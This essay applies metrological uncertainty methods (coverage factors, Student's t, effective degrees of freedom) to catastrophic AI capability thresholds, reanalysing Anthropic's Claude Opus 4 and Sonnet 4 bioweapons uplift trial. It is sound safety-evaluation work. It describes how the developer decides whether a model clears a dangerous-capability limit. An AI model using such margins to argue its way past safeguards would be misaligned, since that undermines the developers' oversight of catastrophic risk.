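# Choosing coverage factors and confidence levels for catastrophic AI capability thresholds

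## What are a coverage factor and a confidence level, and why is k = 2 the habit?

Companies that build advanced AI systems set capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards or a halt. One example is a given level of ability to help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Companies test each new model to judge whether it is above or below the threshold, but the score is inexact because other participants, other questions or another run would have produced a somewhat different one. When a score is just under the threshold, someone has to decide how large the gap must be to conclude that the model is below it.

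Metrologists, who study measurement, estimate the typical size of the error in a result, multiply it by a coverage factor (k), and report the result plus or minus the product. The confidence level is the stated probability that this interval contains the true value. Most laboratories use k = 2, which gives a confidence level of about 95%. They did not adopt this habit with catastrophes in mind, and whether it suits an AI threshold depends on the purpose they adopted it for.

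Anthropic published a close call of this kind in May 2025. Groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% without Claude, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% with Claude Opus 4. The uplift ratio is the assisted score divided by the unassisted one, and Anthropic put it at 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Its threat analysis had indicated that a ratio up to 2.8 kept the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk.

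Both models were therefore under the limit. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not meet the bar for its stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. It judged Opus 4 "sufficiently close" that it could not rule the level out (developers "rule out" a level when they conclude that a model is below the threshold), and it released Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards. That decision seems sensible, but Anthropic did not quantify "sufficiently close", which a coverage factor could do.

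### What is being measured, and how well

Metrologists call the quantity they intend to measure the measurand. In UKAS's *The expression of uncertainty and confidence in measurement* (2024), the British accreditation body tells laboratories to ask one question before any other: "What exactly is it that I am trying to measure?" The answer has to be as exact as the accuracy that someone wants. The standard rulebook of the field, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), illustrates this with a steel bar about a metre long. To state its length to a micrometre, one must specify the temperature and pressure, and to state it to a millimetre one need not bother. Where the definition stays loose, the looseness itself counts as a source of uncertainty. (JCGM is the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which eight international organisations run. Metrologists call its rulebook the GUM, from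 the subtitle *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*.)

AI testing is often loose in this way. Keller, Steed and Bergman, who work on AI measurement at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many evaluations do not specify precisely what they measured, and that some benchmark results lack error bars. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* lists conflating different notions of performance as a common fault. For example, a model's accuracy on the 200 questions in a test is a different measurand from its accuracy on all possible questions of that kind. The same 200 answers give a less certain estimate of the second, because the choice of questions adds random variation. For a danger threshold, the measurand that matters is what a malicious group could do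 with the model in the real world, which is even further removed from the test score. Anthropic calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for that, and says it kept a similar limit anyway to be conservative.

Once the measurand is settled, the evaluator expresses each source of doubt as a standard deviation, called a standard uncertainty (u). JCGM distinguishes two ways to evaluate it. A Type A evaluation applies statistics to repeated observations, while a Type B evaluation relies on other knowledge, such as a calibration certificate, earlier data or experience of how an instrument behaves.

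UKAS uses a thermometer as its example. Five readings in a room give 23.0, 23.4, 23.1, 23.6 and 22.9 °C, with an average of 23.2 °C and a standard deviation of 0.29 °C. An average of five readings varies less than a single reading by a factor of √5, so its standard uncertainty is 0.29/√5 = 0.13 °C, which is a Type A evaluation. The display also rounds to the nearest tenth of a degree, which can shift a reading by up to 0.05 °C either way. If all shifts within ±0.05 °C are equally likely, their standard deviation is 0.05/√3 = 0.03 °C. This is a Type B evaluation, because the evaluator gets the ±0.05 °C from the design of the display, not from the scatter of the readings. Suppose there is also a third source, a calibration certificate for the thermometer that gives ±0.20 °C with k = 2. Dividing by 2 gives a standard uncertainty of 0.10 °C.

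Independent errors partly cancel, so the evaluator adds their squares and takes the root. The result is the combined standard uncertainty:

u = √(0.13² + 0.03² + 0.10²) = 0.167 °C

Squaring gives the largest sources most of the weight, so leaving out the rounding would only change u from 0.167 to 0.164 °C. If a one-unit change in a source changes the result by more or less than one unit, the evaluator multiplies that source's standard uncertainty by the size of the effect before squaring it. The expanded uncertainty (U) is k times u, here 2 × 0.167 = 0.33 °C, so the laboratory reports 23.2 ± 0.33 °C.

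Combining uncertainties by adding their squares is valid only when the errors are independent, and wrongly assuming independence can distort an interval more than a poor choice of k. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors, connected in series, that were each calibrated against the same standard resistor, which has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. Adding squares gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohm for the series. The correct figure is 1 ohm, because any error in the standard shifts all ten values in the same direction. Doubling 0.32 ohm to get a 95% interval would produce one with only about a 47% chance of containing the true value, assuming a normal distribution. A capability test has the same problem when every answer is graded with the same faulty rubric.

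A systematic effect is an error that does not average out when the same test is repeated. JCGM wants evaluators to correct for known systematic effects and to include the remaining uncertainty about each correction. An unrecognised effect cannot enter the calculation. If a testing team never finds the prompt that brings out a model's full ability, and does not suspect that one exists, then u is too small, and using k = 2 doubles a figure that omits the main source of error.

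### From a factor to a probability

Multiplying u by a constant adds no information, as JCGM points out. To say how probable it is that the interval contains the true value, one needs the shape of the error distribution as well as its width. The usual assumption is a normal distribution, the bell curve. Its justification is the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent errors of comparable size comes out roughly normal even if the separate errors do not. For a normal distribution with a well-known u, the figures are these:

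| Coverage factor k | True value within ± k × u | Outside, on either side | Above the upper limit | One-sided confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.27% | 31.73% | 15.87% (1 in 6) | 84.13% |
| 1.645 | 90% | 10% | 5% (1 in 20) | 95% |
| 2 | 95.45% | 4.55% | 2.28% (1 in 44) | 97.72% |
| 2.576 | 99% | 1% | 0.5% (1 in 200) | 99.5% |
| 3 | 99.73% | 0.27% | 0.135% (1 in 741) | 99.87% |

Laboratories normally quote the second column because a customer who buys a 50 mm gauge doesn't want it to be too long or too short. For a capability threshold, only the upper limit matters. If the model's true ability is below the bottom of the interval, the model is further from danger than the test suggested, and no one is harmed. The evaluator therefore needs a one-sided bound, which is a limit that the true value lies below with some stated probability.

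Suppose a model scores 50%, with a standard uncertainty of 5 points, on a test with a threshold of 60%. The score is two standard uncertainties below the threshold. There is a 4.55% chance that the true value is outside 40–60%, but half of that is the chance that it is below 40%, so the chance that the model is over the threshold is only about 2.3%. A developer who applies k = 2 and calls it 95% confidence is therefore being a little more careful than the label suggests. A developer who means 95% one-sided confidence needs only k = 1.645, and could clear a model that scored 51.7% on the same test. The margin implied by "95% confidence" therefore depends on whether the developer means one-sided or two-sided confidence.

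### Where k = 2 comes from

The habit of using k = 2 came out of an effort to make laboratories report their results in the same way. In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures, the highest authority in metrology, noted the lack of international consensus on how to express uncertainty. Its bureau sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories. By JCGM's account, 21 had replied by early 1979, and almost all of them wanted a common procedure, but they disagreed on which one. In 1980 a working group with experts from 11 national laboratories wrote a one-page recommendation. The group told laboratories to express every component of uncertainty as a standard deviation and to combine the components by the usual rule for variances. It did not specify a coverage factor, but laboratories that needed one for a particular application were to state the value they had used.

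The International Committee approved this in 1981 and reaffirmed it in 1986, when it asked participants in its own international comparisons to report one standard deviation. The detailed guide followed in 1993. It also had to serve industry, commerce and regulators, who wanted an interval containing most of the plausible values, and it gave a typical range of 2 to 3 for k. For the many measurements in which errors are close to normal and u is well known, it allowed the shortcut of using k = 2 for about 95% confidence or, "for more critical applications", k = 3 for about 99%.

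National bodies turned the shortcut into a habit. NIST's *Expanded Uncertainty*, a chapter of the institute's guidelines for its own measurements, adopts k = 2 "by convention" to be consistent with international practice, and allows other values only for applications with established and documented requirements. Accreditation spread the same figure to commercial laboratories, which must show an outside body that they are competent. *How to determine coverage factor k*, a guide from the training company isobudgets, says that accredited laboratories are expected to report at about 95% with k = 2.

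### What the convention is good for

A shared coverage factor makes certificates comparable. If one laboratory reported ±0.2 with k = 1 and another ±0.3 with k = 3, a customer who compared only the ± figures would prefer the first, although its standard uncertainty is twice as large. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), the introductory part of the current edition, says that common methods support, among other things, the mutual recognition of calibration certificates and laboratory accreditations.

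The other use is passing results on to laboratories that need them for their own measurements. In a worked example from JCGM, a laboratory calibrates a 50 mm steel gauge against a reference gauge whose certificate states an expanded uncertainty of 75 nanometres with k = 3. The laboratory divides by 3 to get 25 nanometres, then combines this with its own sources of uncertainty, the largest of which is a possible temperature difference between the two gauges (16.6 nanometres). The total is 32 nanometres. This method works with any k, as long as each laboratory states the k it used.

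Anthropic's uplift trial reports scores of 25% ± 13% for the group without Claude and 63% ± 13% for the group with Opus 4, with no coverage factor beside them. The standard uncertainty of a nine-person average is about 4 points if 13 points is the standard deviation of individual scores, about 6.5 if it is a 95% half-width for the average, and 13 if it is already the standard uncertainty of the average. A reader who wants to apply a stricter factor than Anthropic's therefore can't tell which standard uncertainty to multiply.

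The GUM asks for realistic uncertainties and rejects the older custom of inflating them to be on the safe side, because measurement results are passed on to other users. Understating an uncertainty, JCGM says, can make people trust a value too much, with "sometimes embarrassing or even disastrous consequences". Overstating it can lead them to buy needlessly expensive instruments or throw away good products. The supplier of a measurement normally cannot know which mistake would be worse for a later user, and so cannot know which direction is safe.

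That premise fails at a catastrophic capability threshold, because both the user of the result and its use are known. Too small a margin risks a false clearance, in which the developer judges a model to be below a threshold that it has crossed, while too large a margin risks a false alarm, in which the developer treats a harmless model as dangerous and adds unneeded safeguards and delay. A false alarm does real harm, but hardly anyone would consider it as serious as a pandemic. JCGM recommends a symmetric interval for convenience, unless errors in one direction are more serious than errors in the other. It also lets users apply a factor of their own, provided they apply it to a realistic u and state it, so that others can recover u. Industrial inspectors do something similar when they leave a guard band, a gap between the limit and the highest measured value that still passes.

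JCGM also says that the guide does not cover how to decide whether "a certain course of action may be safely undertaken", and that evaluating an uncertainty is different from setting a safety limit. The guide's method for evaluating uncertainty (the measurand, u, the combination of sources) carries over well enough, but a developer who uses k = 2 at a danger threshold needs a reason other than standard metrological practice.

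### The warning about high confidence

On a normal distribution, raising k from 2 to 3 cuts the chance of being above the upper limit from 1 in 44 to 1 in 741. However, Annex G of the GUM warns that justifiable intervals at 99% and higher are especially difficult to obtain, even assuming that nobody has overlooked a systematic effect, because "so little information is generally available about the most extreme portions" of the distributions, known as the tails. This warning is about what evaluators can justify, and the same annex still offers k = 3 for critical work.

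JCGM thinks that in most cases it makes no sense to distinguish a 95% interval from a 94% or 96% one. At higher levels, the assumed shape of the distribution matters more. One of JCGM's examples adds three independent errors, each equally likely to fall anywhere within the same fixed bounds. The sum is close to normally distributed, and its 95% interval is ±1.937 standard deviations, compared with ±1.960 for a normal distribution, a difference of about 1%. At 99% the figures are ±2.379 and ±2.576, a difference of 8%. The normal assumption is cautious in this example because bounded errors have no long tails, so the assumed interval is wider than it needs to be. If errors were occasionally very large, the assumed interval would be too narrow. JCGM adds that the confidence level least sensitive to small departures from normality is 91.7%, at k = 1.73.

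The k = 2 and k = 3 shortcut also depends on three conditions. The result should depend on a significant number of inputs with well-behaved distributions and comparable contributions. Evaluators should know u fairly well, which takes more than a handful of repeats. With only a few, they need a larger k from Student's t-distribution. The result should also change roughly in proportion to small errors in the inputs.

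An uplift trial does not meet these conditions well. Its two main inputs are the scores with and without the model, each averaged over about nine people. The ratio also does not change in proportion to the unassisted score, because that uncertain score is in the denominator. With an assisted score of 63% and an unassisted score of 25%, the ratio is 2.52. A true unassisted score of 30% would lower the ratio to 2.10, while one of 20% would raise it to 3.15, past the 2.8 limit. The same five-point error changes the ratio by 0.42 in the harmless direction and 0.63 in the dangerous one, and a symmetric interval around 2.52 cannot reflect this difference, whatever the coverage factor.

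### Two meanings of "95% confident"

So far we have treated the confidence level as the probability that the true value is inside the interval. Statisticians disagree about whether this interpretation is valid, and the disagreement has practical consequences at a threshold.

On the frequentist reading, probability is how often something happens in a long run of repetitions. A model's true score on a given measurand is a fixed number, so a particular interval either contains it or doesn't, and no probability applies. The 95% describes the procedure. If evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true value. On the other reading, probability measures a degree of belief, and "95%" means that someone with this evidence should be 95% sure that the true value is in this interval. JCGM explains degrees of belief through betting. Someone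 who is indifferent between winning a small sum if an event happens and winning the same sum if it doesn't has a degree of belief of 0.5 in the event. By the same logic, someone who thinks there is a 2.3% chance that a model is over the threshold should regard odds of 43 to 1 against it as fair.

The GUM has to use the second reading because a Type B evaluation has no long run of repeated measurements behind it. JCGM's example is a method with a fixed offset of unknown size, such as one caused by an approximation in a formula. The offset is the same in every repetition, so its uncertainty can't be calculated from frequencies, and a strict frequentist would have to leave it out. An evaluator who allows degrees of belief can describe the offset by a distribution based on what is known about it, and include it like any other source of uncertainty. To keep the two readings apart, JCGM avoids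 the statisticians' term "confidence level" for its own intervals and writes "level of confidence" or "coverage probability", though few people outside metrology observe the distinction.

If all errors are normal, u is well known and the evaluator had no useful prior knowledge of the measurand, both readings give the same interval. Prior knowledge makes them differ. Suppose a rule wrongly clears 2.3% of the models that are just over a threshold and correctly clears half of those under it. Of 1,000 models from a period of fast progress, suppose 900 are just over. The rule clears about 20 of these and 50 of the 100 that are under, so about 29% of the cleared models are over the threshold even though the rule has performed as specified. The person who signs the release wants to know this second percentage, the chance that a model is over the threshold given that it was cleared.

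That person decides once, about one model, and has to weigh the probability of a disaster against what would be lost by holding back. Only a degree of belief can serve as the probability in that calculation, but it depends on judgement. Two competent evaluators with the same test data can disagree about how much ability the test failed to bring out, and so reach different probabilities. The frequentist figure avoids that disagreement by leaving out this kind of uncertainty, which may be the largest kind near a catastrophic threshold.

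## How does a small sample change the coverage factor?

The factors 1.645, 2 and 3 give their stated confidence levels only when u is well known. An evaluator with five or nine observations has to estimate u from their scatter, and by chance the observations may lie closer together than usual. The interval is then too narrow, and the evaluator can't tell this from the data.

A standard deviation estimated from a small sample can be far from the true value. For normally distributed observations, JCGM gives the estimate's relative uncertainty as 76% with two observations, 36% with five, 24% with ten and 13% with thirty. Beyond a handful of observations, this uncertainty is roughly 1/√(2(n − 1)), so it shrinks slowly and is still 10% with fifty. In about 9% of samples of five, the estimate is less than half the true value. An evaluator who applies k = 2 to such a sample gets a narrower interval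 than k = 1 would give with the true standard deviation.

O'Hagan and Cox (2023) describe samples of three or four as commonplace in working laboratories (*Simple informative prior distributions for Type A uncertainty evaluation in metrology*).

### Student's t in place of the normal factor

A small sample requires a larger coverage factor, k, for the same confidence level. The error in an average follows the normal distribution when divided by the average's true standard uncertainty, u, but follows Student's t-distribution when divided by an estimate of u. The t-distribution is also bell-shaped, but it has longer tails because a large error sometimes coincides with an estimate of u that is too small.

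How long the tails are depends on the degrees of freedom (ν), which measure how well u is known. For the average of n observations, ν = n − 1. One is lost because the evaluator measures the scatter around the sample's own average, not around the unknown true value. With infinite degrees of freedom, the t-distribution is the normal distribution. These are the one-sided factors, for a bound that the true value should lie below:

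| Degrees of freedom | 95% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (u known exactly) | 1.64 | 2.33 | 3.09 | 3.72 |
| 10 (eleven observations) | 1.81 | 2.76 | 4.14 | 5.69 |
| 4 (five observations) | 2.13 | 3.75 | 7.17 | 13.0 |

At 95% confidence, the correction for a small sample is mild. The coverage factor is 30% larger than the normal-distribution factor with five observations and 10% larger with eleven. At 99.99%, the factor with five observations is three and a half times the normal-distribution factor.

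This happens because the t-distribution has heavier tails than the normal distribution. Far from the centre, the normal distribution falls off roughly as e^(−k²/2), so a small increase in k adds a lot of confidence. The t-distribution falls off only as 1/k^ν, where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. With 4 degrees of freedom, doubling k divides the remaining risk by about 16, and each further tenfold reduction in risk requires a margin about 1.8 times as wide.

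In the earlier example, a model scores 50%, with u = 5 points, against a threshold of 60%. The chance that the model is over the threshold is 2.3% if u is well known, but 5.8% if u comes from only five runs. At a distance of three standard uncertainties, having only five runs raises the chance even more, from 1 in 741 to 1 in 50. A developer who wanted 99.99% confidence from five runs with this u would need a score of 60 − 13.0 × 5 = −5% or lower, so no model could pass.

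As a rule of thumb, JCGM allows k = 2 and k = 3 without a small-sample correction when there are more than about 10 degrees of freedom. At 11, k = 2 is about 10% too small for a two-sided 95% interval, and JCGM concedes that this "may not be acceptable in some cases". NIST uses the same cutoff, and gives 2.3 as the two-sided 95% factor at 8 degrees of freedom. Real measurements are often near or below this cutoff. Kirkup and Frenkel (2010), in *The t-distribution and Welch–Satterthwaite formula*, say that uncertainties usually rest on fewer than 20 degrees of freedom and sometimes on fewer than 10.

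### Putting several components together

Most results have several sources of uncertainty, some better known than others, so the evaluator needs one figure for how well the combined u is known. Metrologists call it the effective degrees of freedom and get it from a formula that the statisticians B. L. Welch and F. E. Satterthwaite worked out in the 1930s and 1940s:

ν_eff = u⁴ / (u₁⁴/ν₁ + u₂⁴/ν₂ + …)

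Here u₁, u₂ and so on are the components, each already scaled by its effect on the result, and ν₁, ν₂ and so on are their degrees of freedom.

The formula comes from matching variances. Suppose s² is the estimate of a true variance σ² from normal observations with ν degrees of freedom. Then νs²/σ² follows the chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of ν squared standard normal variables. That distribution has mean ν and variance 2ν, and rearranging gives the variance of the estimate itself:

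Var(s²) = 2σ⁴/ν

The combined u² is the sum of the components' squares. If they are independent, their variances add:

Var(u²) = 2σ₁⁴/ν₁ + 2σ₂⁴/ν₂ + …

This sum does not in general follow a chi-squared distribution, but Welch and Satterthwaite treated it as if it did. They chose the degrees of freedom that give the same variance by setting 2σ⁴/ν_eff equal to the sum above. Solving for ν_eff and replacing the unknown true values with their estimates gives the formula. The evaluator then looks up k in the t table at ν_eff, interpolating or rounding down.

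Because the formula for ν_eff uses fourth powers, one large, poorly known component can dominate the result. In JCGM's example of the 50 mm steel gauge, the reference gauge contributes an uncertainty of 25 nanometres with 18 degrees of freedom, and the possible temperature difference contributes 16.6 nanometres with only 2. The temperature component makes up 27% of the combined squared uncertainty but 63% of the formula's denominator. This lowers ν_eff to about 17, which raises the two-sided 99% coverage factor from 2.58 to 2.92.

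The temperature component is a Type B evaluation, so there is no n − 1 to use. JCGM's solution is to run the earlier relation backwards. If a standard deviation with ν degrees of freedom has a relative uncertainty of about 1/√(2ν), then an evaluator who can say how reliable a judged u is can convert that into degrees of freedom:

ν = ½ × (relative uncertainty of u)⁻²

A judgement thought to be reliable to about 25% gets 8 degrees of freedom, the same number as a sample of nine, and one thought to be reliable to about 50% gets 2. JCGM acknowledges that the percentage is subjective.

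### The Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 trial

The bioweapons uplift trial in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) is small enough for these effects to matter. The uplift ratios for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were both below the limit of 2.8, and a coverage factor can test whether they were far enough below it. The calculation below, which is not Anthropic's, assumes that each group had nine people and that the ± figures beside the average scores (13 points without Claude, 11 with Sonnet 4 and 13 with Opus 4) are standard deviations of individual scores.

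The average of nine scores has a standard uncertainty of one third of their standard deviation. That gives 4.33 points for the group without Claude, which is 17.3% of its score of 25. For Sonnet 4 the figure is 3.67 points, or 8.7% of 42, and for Opus 4 it is 4.33 points, or 6.9% of 63. In a ratio, relative uncertainties combine by their squares. For Sonnet 4:

√(0.173² + 0.087²) = 0.194

Each average has 8 degrees of freedom, and the Welch–Satterthwaite formula gives 11.8 effective degrees of freedom for the ratio. It would have given 16 if both scores had contributed equally, but the unassisted score accounts for 80% of the squared uncertainty.

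| | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift ratio | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Relative standard uncertainty | 0.186 | 0.194 |
| Effective degrees of freedom | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| Standard uncertainties below 2.8, linear scale | 0.57 | 3.33 |
| Standard uncertainties below 2.8, logarithmic scale | 0.54 | 2.57 |

The logarithmic scale suits a ratio better than the linear scale, because underestimating the small unassisted score raises the ratio more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. On the linear scale, errors of +0.3 and −0.3 in the ratio are equally likely, whereas on the logarithmic scale the ratio is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of 1.2.

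On either scale, Opus 4 clearly cannot be declared below the limit of 2.8. Its estimated ratio is only about half a standard uncertainty below that limit, and k = 2, like any other coverage factor in normal use, requires a larger margin. With no other evidence, the chance that its true ratio is above 2.8 would be about 30%.

Sonnet 4 is a harder case because the small-sample correction changes whether it clears at some confidence levels. With 11.8 degrees of freedom, the one-sided coverage factors are 2.18 for 97.5%, 2.69 for 99%, 3.06 for 99.5% and 3.95 for 99.9%. Sonnet 4 therefore clears at 97.5% but not at 99% on the logarithmic scale, and at 99.5% but not at 99.9% on the linear scale. It would have cleared in both failed cases with the normal factors, which are 2.33 for 99% and 3.09 for 99.9%.

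One person more or fewer per group would change these results. With ten people per group instead of nine, Sonnet 4 would clear the limit at 99% on the logarithmic scale, and with eight it would narrowly miss 99.5% on the linear one. An evaluator can also avoid the ratio by using Fieller's method. The ratio is below 2.8 exactly when the assisted score is less than 2.8 times the unassisted one, so the evaluator can measure how far 42 is below 2.8 × 25 = 70. The gap is 28 points, with a standard uncertainty of 12.7 points, mostly because any error in the unassisted score is multiplied by 2.8. Sonnet 4 is therefore 2.21 standard uncertainties below the limit with 9.4 degrees of freedom, which clears it at 95% and just misses 97.5%. Of the three methods, this one uses the fewest approximations and is the least favourable to the model.

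The trial supports clearing Sonnet 4 at about 95% confidence. At 99% and above, the result depends more on the analyst's choices than on the data.

The result depends even more on what the ± figures represent. If they are already standard uncertainties of the averages, Sonnet 4 is only 1.1 standard uncertainties below the limit on the linear scale and 0.9 on the logarithmic scale, so it fails at k = 2 on both. If they are 95% half-widths, it passes at k = 2 on the linear scale but fails on the logarithmic scale.

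Besides the trial, Anthropic used automated tests, expert red-teaming (specialists trying to get dangerous help out of the model) and outside assessments. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination. The red-teamers from Deloitte saw substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of the weapons pathway. From Sonnet 4 they saw some improvement, but not enough to increase harm. Every participant in the trial made at least one critical error. Anthropic called the stricter safeguards for Opus 4 a "precautionary, provisional action", and released Sonnet 4 without them.

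The calculation fits both decisions, provided that about 95% is enough for Sonnet 4. Some other evidence was less clear. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic took a score under 50% as ruling the level out and a score over 80% as ruling it in. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, which called for further evaluation. Anthropic also disclosed that the uplift trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was "likely less capable" than the released one. This is a systematic error that would understate the risk, and a larger k for small samples does not correct it. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the result.

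### Where the formula can fail

NIST warns that the procedure "should not be interpreted as being rigorous", because people apply the approximation in situations that nobody has fully investigated. JCGM notes that the t-distribution is exactly right only if the errors are normal, and that effective degrees of freedom correct only for having to estimate u. Nine scores between 0% and 100% are too few to show much about the shape of the errors. They might come from a group in which most people fail and one or two do very well. The average and the scatter would then rise and fall together, so a sample that missed the strong performers would understate both the model's uplift and the uncertainty of that uplift.

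A ratio is a non-linear calculation, and *Disentangling Classical and Bayesian Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis* lists non-linear calculations and asymmetric errors among the matters on which the GUM gives no satisfactory guidance. JCGM has since addressed part of this with an amendment that adds a correction to the estimate when the calculation is strongly non-linear. JCGM drafted the amendment in July 2025, and ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2026) contains the final version. Applied to the uplift trial, the draft's formula would raise Sonnet 4's ratio by about 0.05 and Opus 4's by about 0.08, moving both closer to the limit. The draft does not change the rules for degrees of freedom.

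Dependence between observations is probably the more serious danger. Participants in one group may share something that the other groups lack, such as a tip about how to prompt the model. Suppose this gave any two scores in a group a correlation of 0.1. The scores would lie closer together, which would make the problem harder to notice, and the true standard uncertainty of a nine-person average would be 1.41 times the estimate. Sonnet 4 would then be 1.82 standard uncertainties below the limit on the logarithmic scale, barely enough for 95%. This 41% increase is larger than the small-sample correction, which raises the 99% factor by only 16%. *An extension to GUM methodology* (2013) gives a method for calculating degrees of freedom for correlated estimates, but the evaluator has to know about the correlation first.

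There is also a known bias in the formula, though it happens to be in the safe direction. Satterthwaite was aware that the approximation might work badly with few components and few degrees of freedom. Von Davier (2025), in *An Improved Satterthwaite Effective Degrees of Freedom Estimator*, proposed a correction for weighted sums of variances, and von Davier (2026), in *A Corrected Welch–Satterthwaite Equation*, derived a simpler one. The bias arises in the last step of the derivation, where estimates replace true values. The square of an estimated variance is on average too large, by a factor of (ν + 2)/ν, and this inflates the poorly known components in the denominator most. The corrected formula is

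ν_eff = u⁴ / (u₁⁴/(ν₁ + 2) + u₂⁴/(ν₂ + 2) + …) − 2

In von Davier's simulations with two equal components of 8 degrees of freedom each, the true effective degrees of freedom were 16. The old formula averaged 14.6 and the corrected one 16.2. With 1 degree of freedom each, the true value was 2, and the formulas averaged 1.4 and 2.2. The correction reduces the bias, but its estimates vary more from sample to sample, so an evaluator with a single sample gets a less stable estimate.

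The old formula gives too few degrees of freedom, which makes k too large and false alarms more likely. *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* (2016) reports the same tendency in a related use, where Bell and McCaffrey found tests based on estimated degrees of freedom to be very conservative. The correction changes no result in the uplift trial, where it raises the degrees of freedom from 10.5 to 11.1 for Opus 4 and from 11.8 to 12.8 for Sonnet 4.

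The approximation may fail altogether below about 5 degrees of freedom. *robumeta* (2015), which describes software for combining the results of many studies, cites simulations by Tipton in which it was valid only above 4 degrees of freedom. That is a different application, but it gives a reason to distrust the bottom row of the t table when u has several components. The factor of 13.0 is exact for a single normal average, but using it for a combined result with 4 effective degrees of freedom means extrapolating an already doubtful approximation into the far tail.

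### The Bayesian alternative

Some metrologists would drop effective degrees of freedom. If probability is a degree of belief, u describes what the evaluator knows, and attaching a further uncertainty to it makes little sense. *Bayesian Alternative to the Guide's Use of the Welch-Satterthwaite Formula* (Kacker, 2006) proposed going back to the normal distribution and enlarging u instead. *Towards A Simpler Bayesian Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (Kacker, 2008) calls this approach simpler and more reliable.

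*Comparison of recent estimators of uncertainty on the mean* (2022) gives the usual enlargement for an evaluator who claims no prior knowledge of the scatter. The ordinary standard uncertainty of an average of n observations is multiplied by √((n − 1)/(n − 3)), the standard deviation of the t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This factor is 1.15 for nine observations and 1.41 for five, and it is undefined for two or three.

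This works well at the confidence levels that laboratories use, but not at the higher levels needed for a catastrophic threshold. With five observations, a normal factor on the enlarged u is equivalent to a factor of 2.33 on the original u at one-sided 95%, slightly more cautious than Student's 2.13. At 99.9% the equivalent factor is 4.37, where Student's t requires 7.17, and at 99.99% it is 5.26 instead of 13.0. The enlarged normal distribution has the right width, but its tails are too short. That might be acceptable if many comparable components made up u, since their sum would be closer to normal. In the uplift trial, however, one nine-person average supplies most of the uncertainty.

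O'Hagan and Cox make a better case for Bayesian methods. They object to combining frequentist Type A evaluations with degree-of-belief Type B ones, and they think it unscientific to claim ignorance of the scatter when laboratories usually know a good deal about their own instruments. An evaluator who includes that knowledge in the calculation can often justify a smaller uncertainty from the same few observations. But the prior knowledge must be realistic, or the intervals will contain the true value less often than they should.

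The GUM already permits a simple version of this. In its gauge example, the laboratory takes only five readings, but it knows the scatter of its instrument from 25 earlier ones, so that component has 24 degrees of freedom instead of 4. One could do something similar with the uplift trial by assuming that all three groups have the same true scatter. Pooling them gives a standard deviation of 12.4 points with 24 degrees of freedom. The 99% factor falls from 2.69 to 2.49, and Sonnet 4 is now 2.60 standard uncertainties below the limit on the logarithmic scale, so it clears at 99%. But the assumption may be false. Access to a strong model could easily narrow or widen the differences between people, and groups of nine are too small to show whether it did.

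### A judgement with infinite degrees of freedom

NIST calls the degrees of freedom of a Type B component "more problematic" than those of a sample. The common practice is to set them to infinity, which assumes that the judged u is exactly right. JCGM and NIST both defend this when an evaluator sets limits so wide that the true value almost certainly lies between them. The rounding of the thermometer's display is a fair example.

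The largest judgement in a capability test is how uplift in a trial translates into uplift in the real world. Anthropic says it is not sure about this, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model. Suppose an evaluator judges that this translation adds a relative standard uncertainty of 0.20 to Sonnet 4's ratio. The combined relative standard uncertainty rises from 0.194 to 0.279, which puts the ratio 1.79 standard uncertainties below the limit on the logarithmic scale.

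If the evaluator gives the judgement infinite degrees of freedom, the formula gives the combined result 50, up from 11.8, so adding a guess makes u seem better known than it did from the trial alone. The 95% factor is then 1.68, and Sonnet 4 passes. If the evaluator acknowledges that the 0.20 is reliable only to within about 50%, the judgement gets 2 degrees of freedom and the combined result has 6.6. The 95% factor rises to 1.92, and Sonnet 4 fails. At 99.9%, the factor is 3.3 in the first case and about 5 in the second.

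NIST's case for using infinite degrees of freedom depends on evaluators choosing limits that avoid underestimating the uncertainty. They can do that for a thermometer, but nobody has a record of past errors from which to set such limits for the gap between a two-day written exercise and a real attempt to build a weapon. Assigning 2 degrees of freedom to a judgement about that gap is also a guess, but it reflects how little is known better than assigning infinity does.

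## What confidence level does the cost of a false clearance imply?

Someone has to choose a confidence level before calculating a coverage factor from it, and that choice can determine whether a model is released. In the uplift trial, Claude Sonnet 4 passed at 95%, while the result at 99% depended on the method of analysis. Factory inspectors face a similar choice when a measured value is close to a limit. Metrologists have written rules for deciding whether such a result passes or fails, and they expect the choice of rule to depend on how serious a false pass or a false fail would be.

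### How metrologists pass or fail an item

JCGM's 2012 guide to conformity assessment, a companion to the GUM, distinguishes the tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. For a capability threshold, the tolerance limit is the threshold itself, and the acceptance limit is the highest score at which the developer still clears the model. The guard band is the gap between the two limits.

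The simplest rule, simple acceptance, has no guard band, so an item passes if its measured value is within the tolerance limit. If the value is only just within the limit, the chance of a wrong decision is close to 50%, because about half of the error distribution lies beyond the limit. Laboratories therefore usually combine this rule with a cap on the uncertainty. In one of JCGM's examples, the expanded uncertainty may be at most a third of the largest error permitted for the instrument.

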